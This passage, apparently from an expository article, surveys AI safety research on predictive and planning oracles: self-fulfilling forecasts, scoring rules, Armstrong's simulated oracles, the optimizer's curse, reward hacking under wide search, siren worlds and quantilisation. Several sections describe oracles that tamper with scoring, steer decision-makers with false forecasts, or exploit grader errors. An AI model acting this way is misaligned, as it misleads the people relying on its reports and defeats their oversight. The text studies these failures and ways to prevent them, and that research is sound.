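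How far the forecast strays from the true probability depends on how strongly people react to it. With squared error and two possible outcomes, the gap is at most half the steepest slope of f. In the fund-raising example, that limit is 12.5 percentage points and the actual gap is 7.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. These patterns were artificial, and many real forecasts have much less influence on events, so the figures are better evidence that sizeable errors are possible than of how often they occur.

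A better-designed scoring rule helps only in some cases. For two outcomes, the same paper constructs rules that make the error as small as desired, but the size of the penalties then varies enormously. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a misreport near 67% and a few cents for a misreport of the same size near 50%. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this within a model of yes-or-no predictions.

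The unpredictability term can be removed if the same situation occurs more than once. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring a forecaster by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces. For example, suppose two independent appeals receive the same forecast p and donors react the same way to both. Let y₁ and y₂ be the results, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − f(p))², which is lowest at a fixed point. This method can't be used for a single election or epidemic.

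### Several correct forecasts

A forecaster that reported only fixed points would still have a choice to make whenever there was more than one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI announces the probability of a run on a bank. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

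The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct if announced. Applying squared error to this formula gives the following penalties:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run are both correct and score equally well, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer the one after which the bank probably survives. If the oracle may announce any probability, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the risk, but the announcement makes a run so likely that the penalty is lower than for any correct forecast.

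The middle forecast of 60% scores worst because the event is hardest to predict at that probability. Every strictly proper scoring rule has this bias towards extremes. If one fixed point lies between two others, at least one of those two scores better. Rules that treat the two outcomes differently can break the tie between 10% and 90%, but the designers would have to know which of those forecasts they wanted.

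Elections can have several correct forecasts too. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes an early mathematical analysis of polling, which showed that a pollster can always find at least one forecast that comes true without changing who wins. Another forecast may be just as accurate but change the winner to the candidate who would have lost if nobody had published a forecast.

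Engineers can avoid rewarding the forecaster for its choice among fixed points. They have the program announce a forecast, observe what happens, and adjust the forecast towards the results, without giving it credit for having changed them. Repeating this tends to lead to a fixed point if events don't react too strongly to the forecast. In the bank example, a program that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%, so whether the bank survives depends on the starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues expect such systems to be safer because they don't search for the fixed point with the best score.

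### Armstrong's four oracles

In 2019 Armstrong wrote a simulation in which four designs face the same reactive world. At each step, the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the world then produces a result y. The penalty is (x − y)². The result varies randomly around an average f(x), with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of g(x), so the expected penalty is

(x − f(x))² + g(x)²

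The average result is 2x + 2 for announcements up to −1 and x + 1 between −1 and 1. Above 1 it follows a parabola that peaks when the announcement is a little above 3. Results don't vary for announcements below −2.5. Their standard deviation is 1 for announcements between −2.5 and 1, and equals the announcement above 1. The two fixed points, −2 and 4, therefore have penalties of 1 and 16. Armstrong added a cheating answer with a penalty of zero around 2.5, to represent announcements that score perfectly by tricking the reader or tampering with the scoring.

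The "deluded" oracle ignores its own influence. It starts with a random number, then announces the average of all the results so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. In 69.3% of the runs it settled at 4, the fixed point, with a penalty of 16. In the other 30.7% it fell to the lower limit of −5 and stayed there, with a penalty of 9. The runs split this way because 30% of the starting range lies below −2, where each announcement produces a lower average result. Announcing −3, for example, produces an average of −4, which pulls the next announcement lower still. In both groups the penalty was higher at the end than in the early steps, when the oracle was still learning.

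Perdomo and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem about retraining. If the loss function is well behaved and events respond weakly enough to the model, retraining converges to a stable model, and every stable model is close to an optimal one. Events in Armstrong's world respond too strongly to meet the second condition, because around −2 the average result moves twice as far as the announcement.

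The next oracle is a simple low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of permitted answers, in this case the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 steps trying them in turn, then repeats whichever had the lowest average penalty. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%, both with an expected penalty of 1. At −2 the penalty comes entirely from random variation, while at −3 the result never varies but is always one unit away from the announcement.

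When Armstrong allowed the same procedure 101 answers, spaced 0.1 apart, the oracle could reach −2.5, the best honest-looking answer, with a penalty of 0.25. It also found the cheating answer at 2.5 and gave only that answer for the rest of the run. The 11-answer oracle avoided cheating only because it was limited to whole numbers, and it would have found a cheating answer at 3.

The last design is a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. At each step there is a one-in-ten chance that the world receives 0 instead of the oracle's announcement, and the oracle learns only from those steps. Its estimate quickly settled at 1, the average result when the world receives 0. Cheating brought it no reward, because announcing 2.5 has no effect when the world receives 0 instead.

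| Design | Answer it settled on | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 (69.3% of runs) or −5 (30.7%) | 16 or 9 |
| 11 permitted answers | −2 (50.3%) or −3 (49.7%) | 1 |
| 101 permitted answers | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Scored only on hidden answers | 1 | 1 on hidden steps, all from random variation |

The last oracle predicts what happens when its answer is withheld. On the nine steps in ten when the world receives its answer of 1, the average result is 2. A user who reads the 1 as a forecast of what will happen next is therefore misled, though much less badly than by the first oracle.

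### Forecasters that don't represent themselves

The high-scoring exaggerations in these examples come from a forecaster that takes its own influence into account, and ordinary training may not produce such a forecaster. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a program trained to predict data would model itself, if at all, as one more object in the world, and would not treat its own output as something it could choose. It would then have no way to search for self-fulfilling announcements.

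Several commenters disagreed. One argued that training favours simple programs, and that a program is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor. Lukas Finnveden argued that if engineers score predictions on events that those predictions influenced, training will favour programs that find fixed points, whether or not anyone intended it. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if they trained the program only on events it couldn't affect and then stopped training. Checking for these conditions seems the most useful test for a real system, because engineers can check which data they used, but the test is incomplete. Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a program trained only on historical data might still generalise wrongly once its predictions matter, and that competition between companies could favour such programs even if their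 training doesn't.

Predictions can also become self-fulfilling without any search by the forecaster. Demski's example in the same discussion is a person who often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they are going to do, and then does it. This makes their behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next predictions make their behaviour more regular still. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell's follow-up, describes operators who keep asking the same question because the answer keeps changing. Each new forecast accounts for the reaction to the last one, until they happen to reach a fixed point and the answer stops changing.

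### Forecasts that decide which action people take

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it, so any forecast above 70% is too high and any forecast of 70% or less is too low. An oracle scored by squared error does best by forecasting exactly 70%, which has an expected penalty of 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any higher forecast. Because 70% is not above the threshold, these patients miss the extra care and 90% of them die.

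The obvious solution is to ask for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Both can be correct at once, and the doctors' choice doesn't change that. Boeken and colleagues show that this is guaranteed to work when the forecast affects the event only through the action it is conditional on. A prognosis breaks this condition if it frightens a patient into a worse recovery whatever the treatment.

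A planning oracle's world model makes a forecast for each candidate action. People take only one of the actions, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. Option A succeeds 60% of the time, and option B always fails.

| Forecasts | Action taken | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 0% | A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
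| A 0%, B 1% | B | 0.01² = 0.0001 |

The forecaster gets the company to do something whose result is certain by reporting A as hopeless and B as marginally better. It is not penalised for the false forecast about A, because the company never tries A. Its record will look excellent, since every forecast that anyone can check is correct to within one percentage point. A manager who trusted the oracle because of that record would be rewarding it for steering the company with a false forecast.

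The same thing happens in the intensive-care unit. If the oracle correctly forecasts a 20% risk with extra care and a 90% risk without it, the doctors give the extra care and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the oracle keeps the 90% forecast but reports an even higher risk with extra care, the doctors withhold that care and the expected penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The problem is not limited to squared error. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can secure honest forecasts from a single expert if the decision-maker always takes the best-looking action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, with no bonus for the ones the decision-maker wants. Hudson repeats their example, which uses the logarithmic score. One action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. Honest forecasts lead the decision-maker to choose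 the better action, which gives the expert an expected score of −0.69. Understating the better action's chances leads the decision-maker to choose the worse one, which raises the expected score to −0.56.

### Random choice and payment by results

The fault arises from forecasts that nobody checks, but sometimes taking an action that the forecasts advise against isn't enough by itself to fix it. Suppose the company takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Honest reports have an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.216. False reports have an expected penalty of about 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is still much lower.

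The company must also divide each penalty by the probability with which it chose the action. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) sets out this correction, which turns an ordinary proper scoring rule into a decision scoring rule, one that remains proper when the forecasts affect the decision. If the company chooses an action one time in ten, the penalty for that action's forecast is multiplied by ten. The probabilities cancel, so the expected penalty is the sum of the penalties for the two forecasts, whichever action the company favours. Honest reports have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0 = 0.24 and the false ones 0.6 + 0.0001, or about 0.60, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the choice.

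Yiling Chen and colleagues, who developed this approach, showed that every available action must have some chance of being taken. The company has to try B occasionally, knowing it will fail, and a hospital would sometimes have to withhold care it knows to be effective. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Making the probabilities tiny reduces the harm but increases the data needed to train the forecaster. If the company takes an action once in a million decisions, it learns almost nothing about that action until then, and the action produces an enormous penalty when it is taken. The water company has a hundred possible measures, so it would leave almost all possible policies untried.

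Alternatively, the decision-maker could drop symmetry and reward good results. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed letting the expert choose the action and rewarding the expert in proportion to the value of the outcome. The company would give one point for a success and none for a failure. The expert would then recommend A, which earns 0.6 points on average, over B, which earns none. But it would have no reason to report A's chance of success correctly.

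Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score restores the forecaster's reason to report honestly. Suppose the forecaster receives one point for a success minus c times its squared error. Honest reports earn 0.6 − 0.24c on average and the false ones earn about zero, so honest reports earn more if c is below about 2.5. The limit can be lower for other pairs of actions. If A succeeded only 20% of the time and c were 2, honest reports would earn 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12, and the forecaster would again do better by promoting B. With two outcomes and squared error, any positive c below 1 works for every pair of actions.

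Rewarding a forecaster for results requires the designers to state the value of every outcome, which rewarding accuracy was supposed to avoid. It also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens. Hudson warns that the method can fail when an outcome changes the decision-maker's values or their ability to report them. An oracle rewarded according to a user's stated satisfaction would gain from advice that changed what the user said.

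*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats these remedies and several others as interchangeable ways to score forecasts against a result that the advice can't distort. One of the others uses a substitute result measured before anyone decides. For example, a hospital could ask the oracle to predict the result of a laboratory test due tomorrow, though the test is useful only if its result is informative about the treatment.

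### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's own solution keeps the symmetric rule and always takes the action that looks best, but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If an action makes events easier to predict, it raises every forecaster's score equally, so the gain cancels out.

In the company's case, suppose the first forecaster falsely reports 0% for A and 1% for B, while the second reports honestly. The company uses the more favourable forecast for each action, so it compares 60% for A with 1% for B and takes A. The first forecaster's expected penalty is 0.60, which is 0.36 more than the second's 0.24. Exaggerating B doesn't help either. If the first forecaster gives B a 100% chance, the company takes B, and when B fails, the first forecaster's penalty is one point higher than the second's.

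If both make the same false reports, the company takes B and neither gains on the other. But either forecaster can switch to an honest 60% for A, which makes the company take A and puts that forecaster 0.36 ahead. The false reports are therefore not an equilibrium, which is a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing its own. Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are correct. For actions that aren't taken, forecasters have no incentive to lie, but only a weak incentive to be accurate. A further theorem shows that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so the incentive is unlikely to arise in a system that wasn't designed to have it.

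The method can also handle a very long list of actions. The decision-maker splits the list in half, asks for forecasts conditional on choosing from each half, keeps the better half and repeats. A hundred rounds would be enough for the water company's 2 to the power of 100 policies, although the forecasters would still need to know what the best policy in each half would do. The actions must be described in detail, because forecasters could influence choices that the descriptions leave open. In one example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, and a forecaster predicts a poor meal so that the diner orders something cheap.

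Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user was more likely to take actions whose forecasts looked better. The training deliberately rewarded the forecaster for its effect on the user's choice. Without competition, the forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, while accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The user's results stopped improving at about the same time. When the forecaster competed against a copy of itself, its overall accuracy and the user's results both kept rising.

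A second experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition against an exact copy removed the manipulation about as well as training in which forecasts had no influence. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and by more, perhaps because the more accurate prediction then gained from having its action chosen. The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule and the way the user combined forecasts. They are good evidence that competition can work in training as well as in theory, but every trial used the same kind of toy environment.

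Competition can create a different incentive if a forecaster can influence events by means other than its forecasts. A relative score rewards a forecaster for knowing what its rival doesn't, so it can gain by causing something the rival doesn't expect. Betting markets have this problem. In 2017, a fake poll put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, and the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Whoever published the poll could have profited by betting on the fall, though *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes an expert who thought the main motive was to fool the press. An oracle that can only submit forecasts has far fewer ways to cause such surprises.

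The main theorem also assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, but two copies of one program will usually make the same mistakes. If both wrongly rate a good action as hopeless, nobody tries it and neither forecaster loses any reward. If both overrate a bad action, the decision-maker finds out only after taking it.

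## How a wide search selects errors in the world model and the value function

Even a planning oracle with no reason to mislead anyone makes mistakes. It reports the plan with the highest score, and a plan is more likely to score highest if the oracle has overrated it. A wider search gives the oracle more chances to find a plan that it has badly overrated.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 100 candidate actions are all truly worth 0, and each score differs from the true value by normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages about 2.5. With 10,000 candidates, it averages about 3.9. The recommended action is worth 0 in both cases, so the wider search has only made the oracle overestimate its value by more.

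Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which the highest estimate among three worthless options averages 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but choosing an option because its estimate is high introduces a bias. In a correction to some of their simulated figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the chosen option falls short of its estimate by less when the options' true values are further apart.

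A wider search still helps if some candidates really are better than others. Suppose the true values are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, these averages rise to about 5.4 and 2.7. On average, the wider search finds a better action, but the action's true value is still only half its score.

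As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". When true values average 0 and everything is normal, the adjustment is

adjusted score = score × s² / (s² + n²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and n is that of the noise. If n is the same for every candidate, the ranking doesn't change and the user simply learns to expect less. The recommendation can change when the oracle understands some candidates better than others. Suppose, with s = 1, that a familiar drought order scores 3 with noise of 0.5, and an untried water tariff scores 4 with noise of 2. The adjusted scores are 2.4 and 0.8, so the drought order wins.

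### Rare but very large errors

A simulation can be accurate about thousands of plans and extremely wrong about one, whereas normally distributed errors are almost never many times their usual size. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes this from a milder case in which further optimisation is useless but harmless.

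An invented example shows how a search can improve and then get worse. Suppose true values vary as before, and the oracle scores 999 out of every 1,000 candidates exactly. The remaining one has a flaw that adds 10 to 1,000 points to its score, whatever its true value. If the sample contains any flawed candidates, one of them will win.

| Candidates searched | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average true value of the winner |
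|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

With 10,000 candidates, the oracle does no better than picking an action at random, although 99.9% of its scores are exactly right. This is over-optimisation, which means searching so hard for a high score that the top-scoring action wins because of scoring errors. If these errors were more common among bad actions, the average value of the chosen action would fall below zero.

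*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) gives conditions under which the winner's average true value has at most one turning point as the search intensifies. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall as it does here, or fall and then rise.

Over-optimisation can occur without heavy-tailed errors if the size of the errors depends on the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a case in which plans worth between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans receive exact scores. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre plan with a large error than from an excellent plan.

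### Wrong predictions and wrong values

An overrated plan may fail to produce the predicted future, or it may produce that future exactly and turn out to be bad. Let W stand for what a future is really worth to the people affected, and V for the oracle's value function. The overrating is then

V(predicted future) − W(actual future) = [V(predicted) − V(actual)] + [V(actual) − W(actual)]

The first bracket is the error due to the world model, and the second is the error due to the value function. For example, the water company's simulation might refill an underground reservoir faster than rain can, so the recommended plan leaves the taps dry. Alternatively, the taps might keep running as predicted because the plan drains a river that the value function doesn't count. Comparing the forecast with the result would reveal the mistake about the reservoir but not the one about the river, because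 in that case the forecast came true.

### Planners that exploit a learned world model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on three publicly released world models, which learn from recorded images to predict the outcome of a series of actions. In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach a target in another room. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted endings are closest to the goal, draws 300 more that resemble those 30, and continues for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in an accurate simulator.

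Across 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the world model's predictions kept improving. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore predicted that each action would move the agent half as far as it actually did, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on data kept out of training, which is the usual check, looked normal. The planner's predictions were almost useless for detecting the failures because they ranked a failing plan below a successful one 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining on corrected positions raised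 the success rate to 82%.

The effect varied across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Planning again after a failure also helped, though an oracle that advises on a surgical operation may not get a second attempt. On Wall, an agent that stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan succeeded 88% of the time.

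A wide search can also get past a safety check. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A physics simulator scored each sequence for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers added errors to the simulator, either by putting noise of about 10 centimetres into the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

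| 60 cases, ten attempts each per condition | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The search still helped slightly on average, but the errors removed most of its safety benefit. Performance on some tasks got much worse. For example, the success rate for handing over a soda fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues selected this case because it shows the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts.

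Their analysis of individual decisions is better evidence of the mechanism. They discarded every candidate action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one that made the most progress. They still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates, and in 161 with 75 candidates. A filter that relies on the simulator can't remove dangerous actions that the simulator rates as safe, and a larger sample contains more of them.

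### Answers chosen by a learned reward

Engineers often replace a hand-written value function with a reward model, a program trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A strong search will then favour answers that are far longer than is useful.

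Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the damage from wide search on reasoning problems with checkable answers. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On the harder and more varied problems of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

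Yu and colleagues then trained another program to predict the reward model's internal calculations on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. This program makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward as a penalty. When they chose among 512 answers this way, accuracy rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the smallest penalty gave 80.3% and 22.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing ordinary-looking answers, and including the reward lowered accuracy on BigBench-Hard.

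*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that reward models have light tails, so rare, very large errors are unlikely to explain this kind of decline. It suggests instead that errors and quality are related, in that the features that earn an undeserved reward may also make an answer worse.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

These experiments compare hundreds or thousands of candidates, while Armstrong's thought experiment involves a search through every possible future. In it, people have confined a malicious superintelligence as an oracle. The machine designs future worlds for people to inspect, and if they approve one, a set of instructions brings it about exactly as designed. Safeguards force the machine to carry out each step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of world.

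The machine would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but contains as much hidden suffering as possible. It would have many places to hide the suffering, because any tests people could apply are much simpler than a whole universe.

Armstrong then removes the malicious machine from the thought experiment. The siren world is a possible future whether or not anything designs it, so an exhaustive search for the future that best passes inspection can find it without anything intending harm.

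Siren worlds may be far rarer than good worlds, since they need both the suffering and some means of concealing it. Armstrong argues that the search also favours marketing worlds, which needn't conceal anything terrible but whose resources all go to passing inspection. He compares a world of independently happy people with a world of puppets that can appear to feel anything their controller chooses. The controller can adjust the puppets to score higher on whatever scale the inspectors use, while the happy people are simply living their lives. Adding more tests, such as a computer-written summary, an automated check and a human inspection, doesn't solve the problem, because the search will find the world that is best at passing all three.

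A commenter objected that the highest-ranked world needn't be worse than average. If looking better were unrelated to being better among the worlds that pass inspection, searching harder would be pointless but harmless. Another commenter gave a reason to expect harm: as a world approaches perfection, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting an inspector's bias stays about as easy. Eventually, the easiest way to make the world look better will make it worse. This seems plausible where appearance and quality compete for the same resources, but it doesn't show that the highest-ranked world would be terrible.

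Armstrong concluded that people should search less. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, a random sample of 10^102 worlds will contain about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly none of the dangerous ones. Real samples could never be that large, so he also suggested restricting the search to realistic choices. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to 2^25 (about 33.6 million) possible futures. He thought such a small set was unlikely to include a marketing world, unless one of the decisions was to switch on another machine that optimises for passing inspection.

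People disagree about whether a future could be bad in ways that no inspection would reveal. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, argued that the details of such a world could be beyond description, because people can understand only a limited range of descriptions and there is no reason to think that every world outside that range is good. But he thought a trustworthy AI could summarise the problem by naming the value that the world violates and explaining how it concluded that people hold that value. If nobody could give even a rough summary of this kind, it would be hard to say in what sense the world was against human values.

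Others reject the idea that a world could be bad in a way no one could detect. They would conclude that a world was fine if it still seemed fine after unlimited study, reflection and help from reliable tools. In their view, a preference that could never affect anyone's choices is too weak to make a world terrible. Both positions assume far better inspection than an oracle's users are likely to have. Users who had only an afternoon to read about a future could miss even an ordinary, describable fault.

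### Penalties, softer choices and stopping early

An oracle can penalise candidates whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. On Wall, training several versions of the world model and penalising plans on which they disagreed raised the success rate from 39% to 61%. Tian and colleagues raised it to 76% with a method that needs less computation. A small network infers which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This helped all seven of the planners that often lost good plans. It did not significantly help the other six, and on one task the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

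*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes retraining the world model on the trajectories that the planner produces, so that the model learns about the unfamiliar situations that the search reaches. This is practical for a robot that can practise in a laboratory, but for national economic policy, somebody would first have to carry out the misleading plans and record what happened.

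An uncertainty estimate can be wrong. If an oracle is confident about a badly mistaken forecast, the uncertainty penalty will be small and the oracle may still recommend the plan. Wide searches are good at finding such cases for the same reason that they find overrated plans.

Designers can also use soft selection, which chooses candidate i with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score of i) instead of always taking the top candidate. When λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary maximisation. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments with 75 candidates, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy object positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No setting was best for every kind of error. Khalaf and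 colleagues have a method for calculating a good value of λ, but it requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which an oracle's designers may not have for large decisions.

The system could instead accept the first plan that scores above a threshold. In the invented example with one flawed candidate in 1,000, a threshold of 2 works well, with 4% of accepted plans flawed and an average true value of 2.3. Raising the threshold to 3 makes 43% of accepted plans flawed and lowers the average to 1.9. At 4, 97% are flawed and the average is 0.1. The threshold has to be a score that sound plans reach fairly often, and designers can't tell where that is without some idea of how common the errors are.

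### Quantilisation

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system that limits the expected cost of its actions relative to ordinary ones. It starts with a distribution that gives each action the probability that, for example, a competent person would take it. The oracle ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random in proportion to its original probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that choosing from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of an ordinary action, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

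The proof takes two lines. Let P(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, Q(a) its probability under quantilisation, and c(a) its hidden harm, which is never negative. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action a

sum over a of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over a of P(a) × c(a)

The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. They need only a limit on the average harm of ordinary actions.

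The invented example reaches this bound. If one in 1,000 actions in the ordinary distribution is flawed, drawing from the top 10% gives a flawed action 1% of the time and an average true value of about 1.7. Drawing from the top 1% gives a flawed action 10% of the time and an average of about 2.4, slightly better than the best result in the earlier table. The top 0.1% consists entirely of flawed actions, and their average true value is 0. Once the designers have fixed q, searching more thoroughly doesn't increase the risk.

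Taylor also proved that quantilisation is the best strategy under these assumptions. *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as usual, all the hidden harm might be in that action, so the worst-case expected harm is t times the usual level. To keep the worst case below a limit, the designers must cap t for every action. The strategy with the highest average score under that cap makes the best-scoring actions as likely as the cap allows and drops the rest, which is quantilisation. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this theorem as more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which developers of language models already apply by penalising departures from the original model.

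The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that designers provide information about where to find low-error actions by specifying the distribution and the limit on its average error. If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, drawing from the top 1% could raise the risk to one in 10,000. MIRI adds that quantilizers perform badly in repeated games. Ten choices in a row from the top 10% can make a harmful combination up to 10^10 times as likely as usual.

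The proof also assumes that all hidden effects are harmful. Ordinary actions may have hidden benefits that offset their harms, and selecting the top 10% could lose the benefits while keeping the harms. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the ordinary distribution gives any guarantee.

Drawing from the top 1% of expert proposals also makes the oracle less useful. If an expert would propose a particular drought plan only once in a million attempts, the draw will rarely produce it, even if it is the best plan available. People want a planning oracle partly because it could find such plans.

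### Building a search that works against its own scores

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers shouldn't build this kind of search. He objects to pairing an "actor", which looks for highly rated plans, with a "grader", which rates them. If the actor's only goal is a high rating, it has an incentive to look for plans that the grader overrates, so the actor works against the grader.

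His analogy is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who values hard work, or one who values only what she would judge to be hard work. At first both children behave well. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she rates any plan more highly if it involves time near the teacher. As this child gets cleverer, he finds more of his mother's errors and builds his plans around them. The first child has no interest in those errors, because he isn't trying to get a high rating.

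*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner's follow-up, argues that values like the first child's don't have to hold up against every possible plan. They direct the search by affecting which plans the agent considers next, and an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid plans likely to corrupt its judgement.

Critics reply that this moves the problem to training. Suppose the designers want an AI to value diamonds, but during training they sometimes reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. The AI may then come to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability, even though it has no grader to fool. Critics also argue that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the actor can't find its errors. And they doubt that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, because the process that generates those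 plans may favour bad ones.

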